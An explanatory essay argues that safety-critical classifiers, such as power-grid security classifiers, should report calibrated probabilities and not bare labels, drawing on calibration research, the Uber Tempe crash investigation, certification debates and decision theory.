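# The case for calibrated uncertainty in safety-critical machine learning

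## Classifiers in critical infrastructure and the argument about their outputs

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam". In machine learning, a training procedure fits the sorting rule to past examples whose correct class is already known. Companies that run power grids, water systems and factories have begun to use such classifiers, for instance to identify pumps that may soon fail.

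Many such programs output only a class label. A label without an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong is a *point output*. Some researchers in machine learning and safety engineering think this is too little where a mistake can injure people or black out a city. They want the classifier to report its uncertainty as well, usually as a probability, and they want that probability to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 3% of the cases it puts at 3% should turn out positive. Some of their argument is close to arithmetic, but some of it depends on claims about how models behave in the field and how people use numbers, and those claims could be false.

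### From inputs to a label

A classifier can label the state of a power grid "secure" or "insecure" from measurements such as the voltage at each substation, the flow on each line and the output of each generator. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights set during training, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this layer after layer. It ends with one number per class. These raw scores, or logits, can take any value, including negative ones, and mean little by themselves.

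A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1. For raw scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, one for each of $K$ classes, the softmax score of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the network produces a raw score of 4.0 for "secure" and 0.5 for "insecure". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 1.65, which add up to 56.25. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.971 for "secure" and 0.029 for "insecure". The last step picks the class with the larger score and outputs the word "secure".

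Softmax scores are always positive and add up to 1, whatever raw scores go in, so even an untrained network with random weights produces numbers that look like probabilities. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 3 in 100 of the grid states that score 0.029 really are insecure, and only a comparison with outcomes can show this. Until somebody has made that comparison, "score" is a safer word than "probability".

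The last step is also optional. The network has already computed 0.029 by the time the label appears, and the surrounding software discards it. Passing the score on therefore takes almost no extra work; most of the effort goes into making it trustworthy. Older methods have the same structure. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electric load, describes logistic regression as a method that assigns a probability to each outcome and then classifies the result into one category. With two classes, softmax reduces to the same formula. Some other classifiers, such as support vector machines, don't produce a probability on their own, so engineers have to fit an extra step to get one.

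### Two senses of "deterministic"

Engineers who build safety systems often ask for "deterministic" software, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the system is *repeatable*, giving the same output every time for the same input, or that it gives a point output. A system can have either property without the other. The grid network above has fixed weights, so it returns 0.971 and 0.029 every time it receives the same measurements. It is therefore repeatable, but it reports a score rather than a point output.

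Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, show the opposite combination, in that they can give point outputs that are not repeatable. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries, explains that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same prompt does not always bring the same response. An operator who asked such a model whether the grid was secure might get "secure" at noon and "insecure" five minutes later from identical data, with no uncertainty stated either time.

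Repeatability is useful because it lets testers reproduce failures and investigators replay logged inputs after an accident. A classifier that outputs probabilities can be repeatable too, as long as the same input always gives the same probability. It can also control a circuit breaker, which can only open or close, because a fixed threshold on a repeatable score gives a repeatable command. Someone who rejects uncertainty estimates because "safety software must be deterministic" assumes, without argument, that repeatable software can't output probabilities.

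### Where classifiers advise and where they act

Homeland Security News Wire's *Essential Digital Technologies Are Critical Infrastructure* defines critical infrastructure as the systems essential to everyday life, such as the electrical grid, food and water systems, roads and bridges, finance, and health care. Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment.

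CISA's guidance sorts the uses of AI in critical infrastructure by the Purdue model, which divides industrial control systems into layers, from sensors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. At level 1, according to CISA, some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained classifiers for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing load and keeping equipment in a known safe state. A classifier's label at this level can lead directly to an action. At level 2, models search data from supervisory systems for early signs of equipment trouble and alert an operator. At level 3, they predict when machines will need maintenance and make recommendations to staff. The guidance lists both established and potential uses, so some may not be running today.

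The evidence of use on power grids is uneven. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, operators in the United States and elsewhere have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. The Texas review describes more limited use in ERCOT's control rooms. ERCOT has applied machine learning to forecasting, for example of how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and was still developing a tool to detect anomalies in market prices. The review lists contingency classification, which means sorting possible equipment failures by how dangerous they would be, only as a possible use in the industry. It says adoption has been slow, partly because the models are hard to interpret.

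Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe a faster change in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study published in December 2026. They argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while efforts to safeguard against the risks lag behind. A failed model at a bank may mean a needless fraud alert, they note, but a failed control system at an electric or water utility may mean no power or water. The Texas inventory suggests that "essential" is premature for at least one large grid operator. The study's forecast about staff is more relevant to classifier outputs. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to displace human labor gradually and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. An operator with time to check only a few of the day's labels can't tell which ones to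 check if they all read "secure".

AI models may be least prepared for the worst moments. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems able to cope with uncertainty that statistics can represent still struggle with cascading failures and crises that exceed their training assumptions. RAND similarly worries that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data barely covered.

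Official guidance already covers part of what advocates of uncertainty reporting want. CISA tells owners to understand the states in which a system can fail to give accurate results, to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. It also tells them to set thresholds at which control reverts to systems without AI, and it holds humans ultimately responsible for functional safety. But a false-positive rate is calculated across thousands of cases, so it does not help the operator tell a routine label from a doubtful one. The advocates want an uncertainty figure for each case.

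### Safety as less risk and less ignorance

The argument for supplying that figure comes from a definition of safety. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, noted that engineers have separate safety rules for vehicles, food and chemical plants, and looked for a definition general enough to cover machine learning too. He defined safety as reducing or minimizing the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, credit the idea to Möller and colleagues, who had proposed it for engineering in general.

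The terms have exact meanings. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a badly chosen headline on a news site is no safety matter. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. With epistemic uncertainty the probabilities themselves are unknown, or only partly known, because someone lacks knowledge that could in principle be had. (Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance and remains even with the best possible model.)

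Ordinary training deals with risk alone. It looks for the rule $h$ with the smallest average loss on $m$ past examples,

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its true class, and the loss $L$ measures how far the prediction was off. Varshney finds several things missing from this formula. The examples may come from different conditions than those the system will meet. Even if they come from the right conditions, they may leave whole regions of possible inputs empty, and there the output depends on the built-in assumptions of the method and not on data. An average is also thin comfort to someone who makes only a few decisions, since the losses on a handful of cases can be far worse than the long-run mean. And $L$ usually measures prediction error in the abstract, when what matters is injury or death.

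A web portal choosing headlines avoids most of these problems because it can learn from billions of clicks and no single mistake hurts anyone. Varshney contrasts it with medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where errors have serious consequences, predictions are few and the training data may not be representative. Varshney and Alemzadeh extend the analysis to systems that combine computation with physical parts, such as the smart grid. These systems have so many possible states that no training set covers even a modest share of them.

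The definition calls for reducing uncertainty, so it does not by itself show that a classifier should report it. Reporting uncertainty does not reduce it: a grid that is about to fail is in the same danger whether the screen shows "secure" or "secure, 97%". The report helps only if someone acts differently because of it. In discussing systems that remain safe when they fail, Varshney describes one way this can happen. A model can decline to answer when it cannot do so reliably, and a human operator then examines the case. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that this works only when there is enough time. When a decision must be made within milliseconds, the only options are devices that stop operations in a reasonable manner, like the dead man's switch on a train.

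Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. Varshney acknowledges this view but keeps risk and uncertainty separate. If the theorists are right, one good probability could in principle give the operator all the information needed. But if Varshney is right, a 3% estimate means something different for a grid state unlike any in the training data than for a familiar one, and the operator should know which case applies.

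Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Uncertainty Quantification* calls uncertainty quantification a key element of nuclear reactor safety and a requirement in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's framework for licensing advanced reactors. The laboratory is concerned with digital twins, computer models that mirror a physical plant. Where engineers know the sources of uncertainty well, they propagate them through the simulation to find out how uncertain its results are. A trained machine learning model inside the simulation adds sources that they do not clearly know, such as imperfect training data or training error, and they must first estimate those from new observations.

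The precedent shows that a regulator can make such a demand of a dangerous industry, and according to Argonne, meeting it lowers licensing and operating costs. It applies only partly to a grid classifier, which must produce an uncertainty estimate for each new case within seconds and without an engineer's review, whereas a reactor developer has months to study a simulation of known physics.

### A grid operator with three choices

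A classifier that labels the present state of a power grid "secure" or "insecure" provides a simple example for testing the argument with numbers. "Insecure" is the positive class. A grid is secure here if it would survive the loss of any one major component, such as a large generator or a transmission line. Grid engineers call this the N-1 criterion.

Fast classifiers are attractive because full simulations, though they would give a better answer, are slow. ERCOT says its security-constrained studies, which look for the best way to run the grid within its safety limits, are so computationally intensive that it has to restrict their scope in real time. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reported in July 2026 that Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory puts the number of plausible grid scenarios as high as billions and says that operators evaluate only a handful. He also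 claims that learned models can speed up some grid studies as much as a thousandfold, but he was describing his own teams' work, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

The operator can do nothing, redispatch, or have an engineer run the full simulation and redispatch only if it shows the grid is insecure. Redispatching means changing how much each generator produces so that the lines have more spare capacity.

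| Action | Cost if the grid is secure | Cost if the grid is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1000 |
| Redispatch | 10 | 10 |
| Run the full simulation | 2 | 12 |

The costs are invented, and their unit is arbitrary. The example assumes that redispatch always works and that the simulation is always right and finishes in time. A real grid in an insecure state gets into trouble only if a component then fails, so the 1000 is best read as an average over cases with and without a failure. The costs are lopsided, as they are in real operations, with a missed danger costing a hundred times as much as an unnecessary precaution.

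### The argument in four premises

The case for calibrated uncertainty depends on all of the following. An *overseer* here is the person who must approve, override or take responsibility for a decision that the system informs.

1. A point output hides how likely it is to be wrong.
2. The right action depends on that likelihood and on its source.
3. Engineers can estimate the likelihood well enough for others to rely on it.
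4. Overseers and automatic rules decide better with the estimate than without it.

If all four hold, a classifier in a safety-critical setting should report calibrated uncertainty and not a bare label.

The first two premises are mostly matters of logic and decision theory, and the table above is enough to check much of the second. The phrase "and on its source" refers to Varshney's distinction between uncertainty from missing knowledge, which more data or a closer look may remove, and uncertainty from chance, which they will not. The third premise is empirical and the most likely to fail. If it is false, the operator gets a wrong number that looks exact, and she may trust it more than she would have trusted a plain "secure".

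The fourth is also empirical, but the evidence for it must come from control rooms and the rules inside automatic controllers, and improving the models cannot replace that evidence. If an operator receives a perfectly calibrated probability of 3%, takes it to mean "fine" and does nothing, she has acted as she would have on the label alone.

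## How a single answer hides uncertainty

The first premise of the argument is that a point output hides how likely it is to be wrong. The grid classifier's software, for example, computes a score of 0.029 for "insecure" and then discards it. Showing the score would give the operator only part of the missing information. The score itself may be wrong, and it may rise when the grid enters a state unlike anything in the training data. It also comes from a single trained network, and another with equally good test results might have given a different answer.

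### What the top class leaves out

With two classes, the softmax score depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 0.04 in favor of "secure" gives that label a softmax score of 0.51, and a gap of 6.9 gives it 0.999. The operator sees "secure" in both cases, but if the scores are calibrated, about 49 in 100 labels scored 0.51 are wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,000 scored 0.999.

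An error rate from testing does not repair this. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 grid states "secure", 900 of them with a score of 0.999 and 100 with a score of 0.70. About 1 of the 900 and 30 of the 100 will really be insecure, so the tester correctly reports that 3% of "secure" labels are wrong. An operator who knows only that figure has to treat all 1,000 states alike. With the scores, she could run the full simulation on 100 of them and find nearly every error. (The gain depends on the scores varying. If every state scored 0.97, the label and the error rate together would tell her just as much.)

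A label can hide more uncertainty when there are more classes, because the top class can then have a lower score. With three classes, a score of 0.36 is enough to produce a label if the other scores are 0.33 and 0.31. A slight change in the input can then switch the label, and software that receives only the labels can't distinguish this from a real change in the object.

### Scores that are too high or too low

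Passing on the score helps only to the extent that the score is accurate, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that it often was not. They compared the winning class's score, usually called the confidence, with how often that class was correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped test cases by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A classifier that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 80% has a gap of 10 points and is overconfident.

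LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had a calibration error of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A modern 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53%. Most combinations of network and dataset in the study, including some that classified text, had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. Calibration error was below 1% on two datasets, where the networks made few mistakes anyway.

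The training loss is part of the explanation. The usual loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gives the true class. Once a large network sorts almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by pushing their scores towards 1. The loss is 0.105 at a score of 0.90 but only 0.010 at 0.99. On new examples the scores are just as high, but more of the labels are wrong. Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a ResNet. Its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them rose because its probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks tended to have worse calibration, though the team did not claim to have shown the cause.

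Later measurements don't support a general rule that neural networks are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that the newest were among the best calibrated, especially those that didn't use convolutions, the sliding filters in earlier image networks. Training on 300 times as many images had no consistent effect on calibration, so they suspected that network design matters more.

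*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found the opposite fault, underconfidence, in a still newer group of networks. On familiar images, networks such as ConvNeXt were right more often than their scores implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Underconfidence is usually the safer fault, but an operator who sees 10% where the true figure is 3% will order unnecessary precautions. The study also tested X-rays, ultrasound images, skin photographs and retinal scans. On these medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, so a ranking based on web photographs could mislead a hospital.

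Overconfidence also persists. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) uses 13 datasets to test seven models that estimate the shape of a scene from images. The models were overconfident wherever the auditors could check them against the truth, especially where their confidence was highest. When the auditors trained a confidence component until it stopped improving, it was calibrated on its training images but overconfident on new ones. These models estimate positions rather than choose classes, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy. Within an image, however, the confidence scores ranked the errors correctly. Scores can therefore all be too high and still help an operator decide which cases to check first.

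Models that answer in words can also be poorly calibrated. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested models that process both images and text by asking them to state their own confidence. Most of those tuned to follow instructions or to reason in text had calibration errors above 0.25 in the majority of tests, and they tended to be overconfident. Models built to reason about images did better. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on human feedback consistently made calibration worse. Newer models have since replaced those behind both findings, and confidence stated in words is not the same as a softmax score.

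Choosing a simpler method does not necessarily avoid the problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, the older method in ERCOT's review, can be overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. The size and even the direction of the error thus depend on the model, the training and the data. Almost all of these measurements come from images, and none come from a power grid. Unless the scores are checked against the grid's own records, a score of 0.029 for "insecure" could correspond to a true frequency of 1% or 10%.

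### Confidence far from the training data

Such a check covers only conditions that appear in the records. For inputs far outside those conditions, the scores of a common type of network tend to certainty, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks apply a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, to the sums in every layer.

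The proof takes an input $x$, multiplies all its numbers by a factor $\alpha$, and follows what happens as $\alpha$ grows.

1. For any given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so the raw score of class $k$ has the form $f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$. Here $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ means that the network multiplies each measurement by a weight and sums the results, and $a_k$ is a constant.
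2. The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own weights and constants. The regions are convex: a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
3. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The line can't leave a convex region and come back, so it passes through each region at most once. Since there are finitely many, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
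4. In that last region the raw scores are $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, so each changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate, $k^*$, overtakes the others, and its lead keeps growing.
5. Softmax turns this growing lead into a score for $k^*$ of

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x \rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x \rangle$ is negative, so the exponentials shrink towards 0 and the score tends to 1.

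The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network. In the grid example, "secure" led by 3.5 and scored 0.971. If the lead grew in proportion to the measurements, doubling every measurement would raise the score to 0.9991, and tripling them would raise it to 0.99997. The network would then assign near-certainty to "secure" in a condition no grid has ever been in.

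A simple range check would catch an event as unlikely as every voltage on a grid tripling. Hein and colleagues also point out that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixels and sensor readings can't. They therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. When they forced the enlarged images back into the valid range of pixel values, where a range check would pass them, at least 98.7% still received a confidence above 95%.

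A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of those classes. An operator who saw a score of 0.80 would be unlikely to guess that every label the network could give was wrong.

Adjusting the scores afterwards does not remove the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant, only slows the growth of the lead, and a rule that rejects inputs with low scores won't reject these. Changing the network can help. Hein and colleagues showed that networks whose units respond to the distance from known examples give roughly equal scores to all classes when an input is far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network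 and proves that this stops confidence in the original classes from growing arbitrarily high. The theorem therefore describes a fault in a widely used design, and engineers who know about the fault can avoid it.

### Equal test results, different answers

Even a score with no such fault comes from only one of the many networks that the same training could have produced. Training starts from random weights, and a different start leads to different final weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from familiar conditions. The test then can't show which of them will do well in other conditions.

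In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

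Two copies gave different labels to 24.5% of the ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object. On ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 50.9%. A user with a single copy would not see these disagreements.

The scores can diverge as well as the labels. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random start. For two of the versions, they plotted predicted probabilities against outcomes. The curves were nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for a fifth type that the training data did not include. A hospital that had checked either version only on the familiar cameras would not have seen this difference.

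The same could happen with ten grid classifiers that all pass the same tests. In a heat wave with two lines out of service, six might output "secure" and four "insecure". An operator who has only one of the six sees "secure, 97%", which doesn't reflect the four that disagree. This is epistemic uncertainty in Varshney's sense, because records from similar heat waves could in principle show which classifiers are right. Running several models as an ensemble exposes some of this uncertainty.

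Copies of a model trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement proves less than their disagreement does. On ObjectNet, the average accuracy was 25.9%, but two copies gave the same label for 49.1% of the images. Both can have been right on at most 25.9% of the images, so they agreed on a wrong label for at least 23%.

### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash shows what can happen when software acts on a series of single labels. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

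The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then used the typical goal of that class, such as driving along a lane, and the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the earlier positions, so it often treated the woman as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
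|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
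| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software never labeled the woman a pedestrian. She was walking steadily across the road during these seconds, which her earlier positions would have shown. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for her crossed the car's. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

The uncertainty was hidden in the handover from classification to path prediction. The repeated changes of label were a sign that the software could not identify the object, but the path prediction treated each new label as settled and started again. Scores for all the classes could have shown that the evidence was divided, and a planner could have slowed the car until the evidence was clearer. Whether the scores were close is unknown, since the timeline lists labels but not scores.

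The crash is weaker evidence for calibrated probabilities than it may seem, because Uber's fix did not depend on them. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran that test itself, on a crash it already knew about, but the result suggests that discarding the positions did more damage than discarding the scores. The original software also did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and better class probabilities would not have changed that.

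Several causes had nothing to do with the classifier. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB attributed the poor supervision of operators and the weak risk assessment to an inadequate safety culture at Uber.

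When Uber's software recognized an emergency, it held off braking for one second, during which the car covered about 60 feet, and it did not alert the operator. Uber said it had feared false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The delay was a crude way of dealing with uncertainty because it lasted a full second however strong the evidence was. Even after the delay, the software was not designed to brake hard if braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it.

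### The objection from certification

Engineers who certify safety-critical software may accept all this and still want a plain label. They argue that certification needs predictable behavior, meaning that an assessor must be able to state what the software will do in a given situation and confirm that it does. A single case can show whether a label is right, but it can't prove a probability wrong. A probability can also take countless values, and everything that uses it becomes harder to verify.

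*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers on the subject, with an emphasis on transport. It defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, includes a requirement to test the conditions that contribute to each decision in the code. That works when programmers have written the rules, but for a trained classifier, an assessor has to consider the data and the training as well as the code. Tambon and colleagues knew of no certification method for such software when they wrote.

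This difficulty also applies to a classifier that outputs only labels, because an assessor who wants to know when the label will change must still examine the scores behind it. A label can even be harder to predict than a score. If rounding in one sensor moves the score for "secure" from 0.501 to 0.499, the label changes to "insecure", and a tester who sees only the labels cannot tell that the score barely moved.

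Assessors can reasonably demand repeatability, and a fixed network that outputs scores is repeatable. Tambon and colleagues also list uncertainty among the main pillars of certification research, alongside robustness and verification, and they criticize an existing road-vehicle standard for offering no strict criteria on uncertainty.

The objection is partly right. Some methods estimate uncertainty by random sampling while the system runs, for example by switching off a different random part of the network on each pass and comparing the results. The same grid state can then score 0.03 at one moment and 0.05 at the next, and if the threshold for calling an engineer is 0.04, the action changes too. Developers can fix the random seed so that investigators can replay a decision exactly, but the assessor then has to ask whether another seed would have led to a different decision.

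Approval of a classifier also does not carry over to a retrained version, whether or not the classifier outputs scores. Each trained network may be perfectly repeatable, but the same code and data can produce another network that behaves differently in new conditions, as the 50 copies showed.

The scores also create extra work. A rule that chooses between doing nothing, running the simulation and redispatching needs two thresholds, while a plain label needs one, so there are more boundaries to test. An assessor also needs many recorded outcomes to check a claim such as "3% of these states are insecure", and these accumulate slowly on a grid that rarely comes close to failure.

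## Why the right action depends on the probability of error

Suppose the power grid operator knows the true probability $p$ that the grid is insecure, given everything her instruments measure. When the label is "secure", $p$ is also the probability that the label is wrong. The argument's second premise is that the right action depends on this probability and on its source. We can check that it depends on the probability using only the cost table.

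### Expected costs in the grid example

The expected cost of an action is its average cost over many grid states with the same $p$. It weights the cost in a secure grid by $1-p$ and the cost in an insecure one by $p$:

- Doing nothing costs $0 \cdot (1-p) + 1000p = 1000p$.
- Redispatching costs 10 in either case.
- Running the full simulation costs $2(1-p) + 12p = 2 + 10p$.

If there is no time for a simulation, redispatching is cheaper than doing nothing when $1000p > 10$, or $p > 0.01$. If there is time, running the simulation is cheaper than doing nothing when $p$ is above about 0.002, where $1000p = 2 + 10p$, and cheaper than redispatching when $p$ is below 0.8, where $2 + 10p = 10$.

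| $p$ | Do nothing | Redispatch | Run the full simulation | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 2.01 | Do nothing |
| 0.03 | 30 | 10 | 2.3 | Run the full simulation |
| 0.4 | 400 | 10 | 6 | Run the full simulation |
| 0.9 | 900 | 10 | 11 | Redispatch |

A classifier that outputs the more probable class labels the first three of these states "secure". At $p = 0.03$ the label is right 97 times in 100, but an operator who relies on it and does nothing pays on average 13 times as much as one who runs the simulation.

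Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule, which is to choose whatever has the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as if the less probable class were true. A bank can be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With two classes and two actions, the rule comes down to a single threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes it as

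$$T = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the extra cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the extra cost of a missed danger. An unnecessary redispatch costs 10 more than doing nothing. A missed danger costs 990 more than redispatching, because the redispatch would have cost 10 anyway. The threshold is therefore 10/1000, or 0.01. It equals 0.5, where an ordinary classifier draws the line, only if both mistakes are equally bad.

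How much the operator gains from a separate $p$ for each state depends on her other options. Of the 1,000 states labeled "secure", 900 have $p = 0.001$ and 100 have $p = 0.30$. If she trusts every label and does nothing, the expected cost is 30,900. If she knows only the 3% average error rate, her best policy is to simulate all 1,000 states, which lowers the expected cost to 2,309. If she knows each $p$ and simulates only the 100 doubtful states, it falls to 1,400. Most of the saving therefore comes from knowing the average error rate, which any competent tester could measure. The separate probabilities matter more when there is no time to simulate. Without them, she would have to redispatch for all 1,000 states, at a cost of 10,000, whereas with them she would redispatch for only 100, for an expected total of 1,900.

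### Why the probability is enough

The operator can reduce the thousands of measurements from her instruments to one number without losing anything useful. Simeone (2026) explains why in a set of lecture notes, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. In his setup, an agent receives an observation $o$ but can't see the true state $s$. It chooses an action $a$ and obtains a utility $u(s, a)$, which is a negative cost in the grid example. To maximize its average utility, the agent needs only the probability of each state given the observation, $p(s \mid o)$.

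The reasoning is short. What the agent does after one observation has no effect on its results after another, so it can maximize the average separately for each observation. The average utility of an action after observation $o$ is

$$U(a \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\, u(s, a)$$

and the observation enters this formula only through the probabilities. Two observations that give the same probabilities therefore have the same best action. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

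With two classes, $p$ is all the operator needs to know about the grid to choose an action. One grid may have low voltage in the north and another an overloaded line in the south, but if $p$ is 0.03 for both, she should run the simulation for both. This assumes that costs depend only on the action and on whether the grid is secure. If redispatching costs more in the north, she needs to know that too. An ordinary label is not enough, because it is the same for $p = 0.001$ and $p = 0.4$, which call for different actions.

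### Guarantees and worst cases

An operator who will have to explain every blackout may prefer a result she can count on to the best average result. *Value-at-risk*, a measure from finance, is one way to express this preference. For a chosen risk level $\alpha$, say 5%, the value-at-risk of an action is the best result that the action achieves or exceeds with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. For costs, it is the lowest limit that the cost stays within at least 95% of the time.

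An agent with this aim can work from a prediction set instead of a probability. For the grid, the set contains "secure", "insecure" or both, and the method that produces it must ensure that the true class is included with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The agent then applies the max-min rule, which means it finds the worst result of each action over the classes in the set and picks the action whose worst result is best.

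Simeone gives a short proof of the rule's guarantee. If the true class is in the set, the chosen action can't turn out worse than its worst result over the set. The set contains the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the result is at least as good as that worst result with at least the same probability. He also proves that if the set is well chosen, the rule finds the action with the best value-at-risk, so an agent that aims for the best value-at-risk loses nothing by working from a set.

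Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, had already proved a similar result for sets that include the true class with the stated probability only on average over all cases, a weaker guarantee that finite data can support. They also showed that for $\alpha$ below 0.5, an agent that knows only the set can't improve on the max-min rule if it wants to be safe against every distribution compatible with the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) connects the max-min rule's caution to the fact that a set lists the classes that remain possible but doesn't quantify the risk.

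In the grid example, the rule can meet its guarantee without selecting the action with the lowest average cost. At $p = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the set can consist of "secure" alone, since that is right 97% of the time. The worst cost of doing nothing over this set is 0, so the rule selects doing nothing. This costs 0 in 97% of such cases, which satisfies the 95% guarantee, but 1000 in each of the others. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the set must contain both classes. The worst costs are then 1000 for doing nothing, 10 for redispatching and 12 for the simulation, so the rule selects redispatching. With these costs it never selects the simulation, although that has the lowest average cost at $p = 0.03$.

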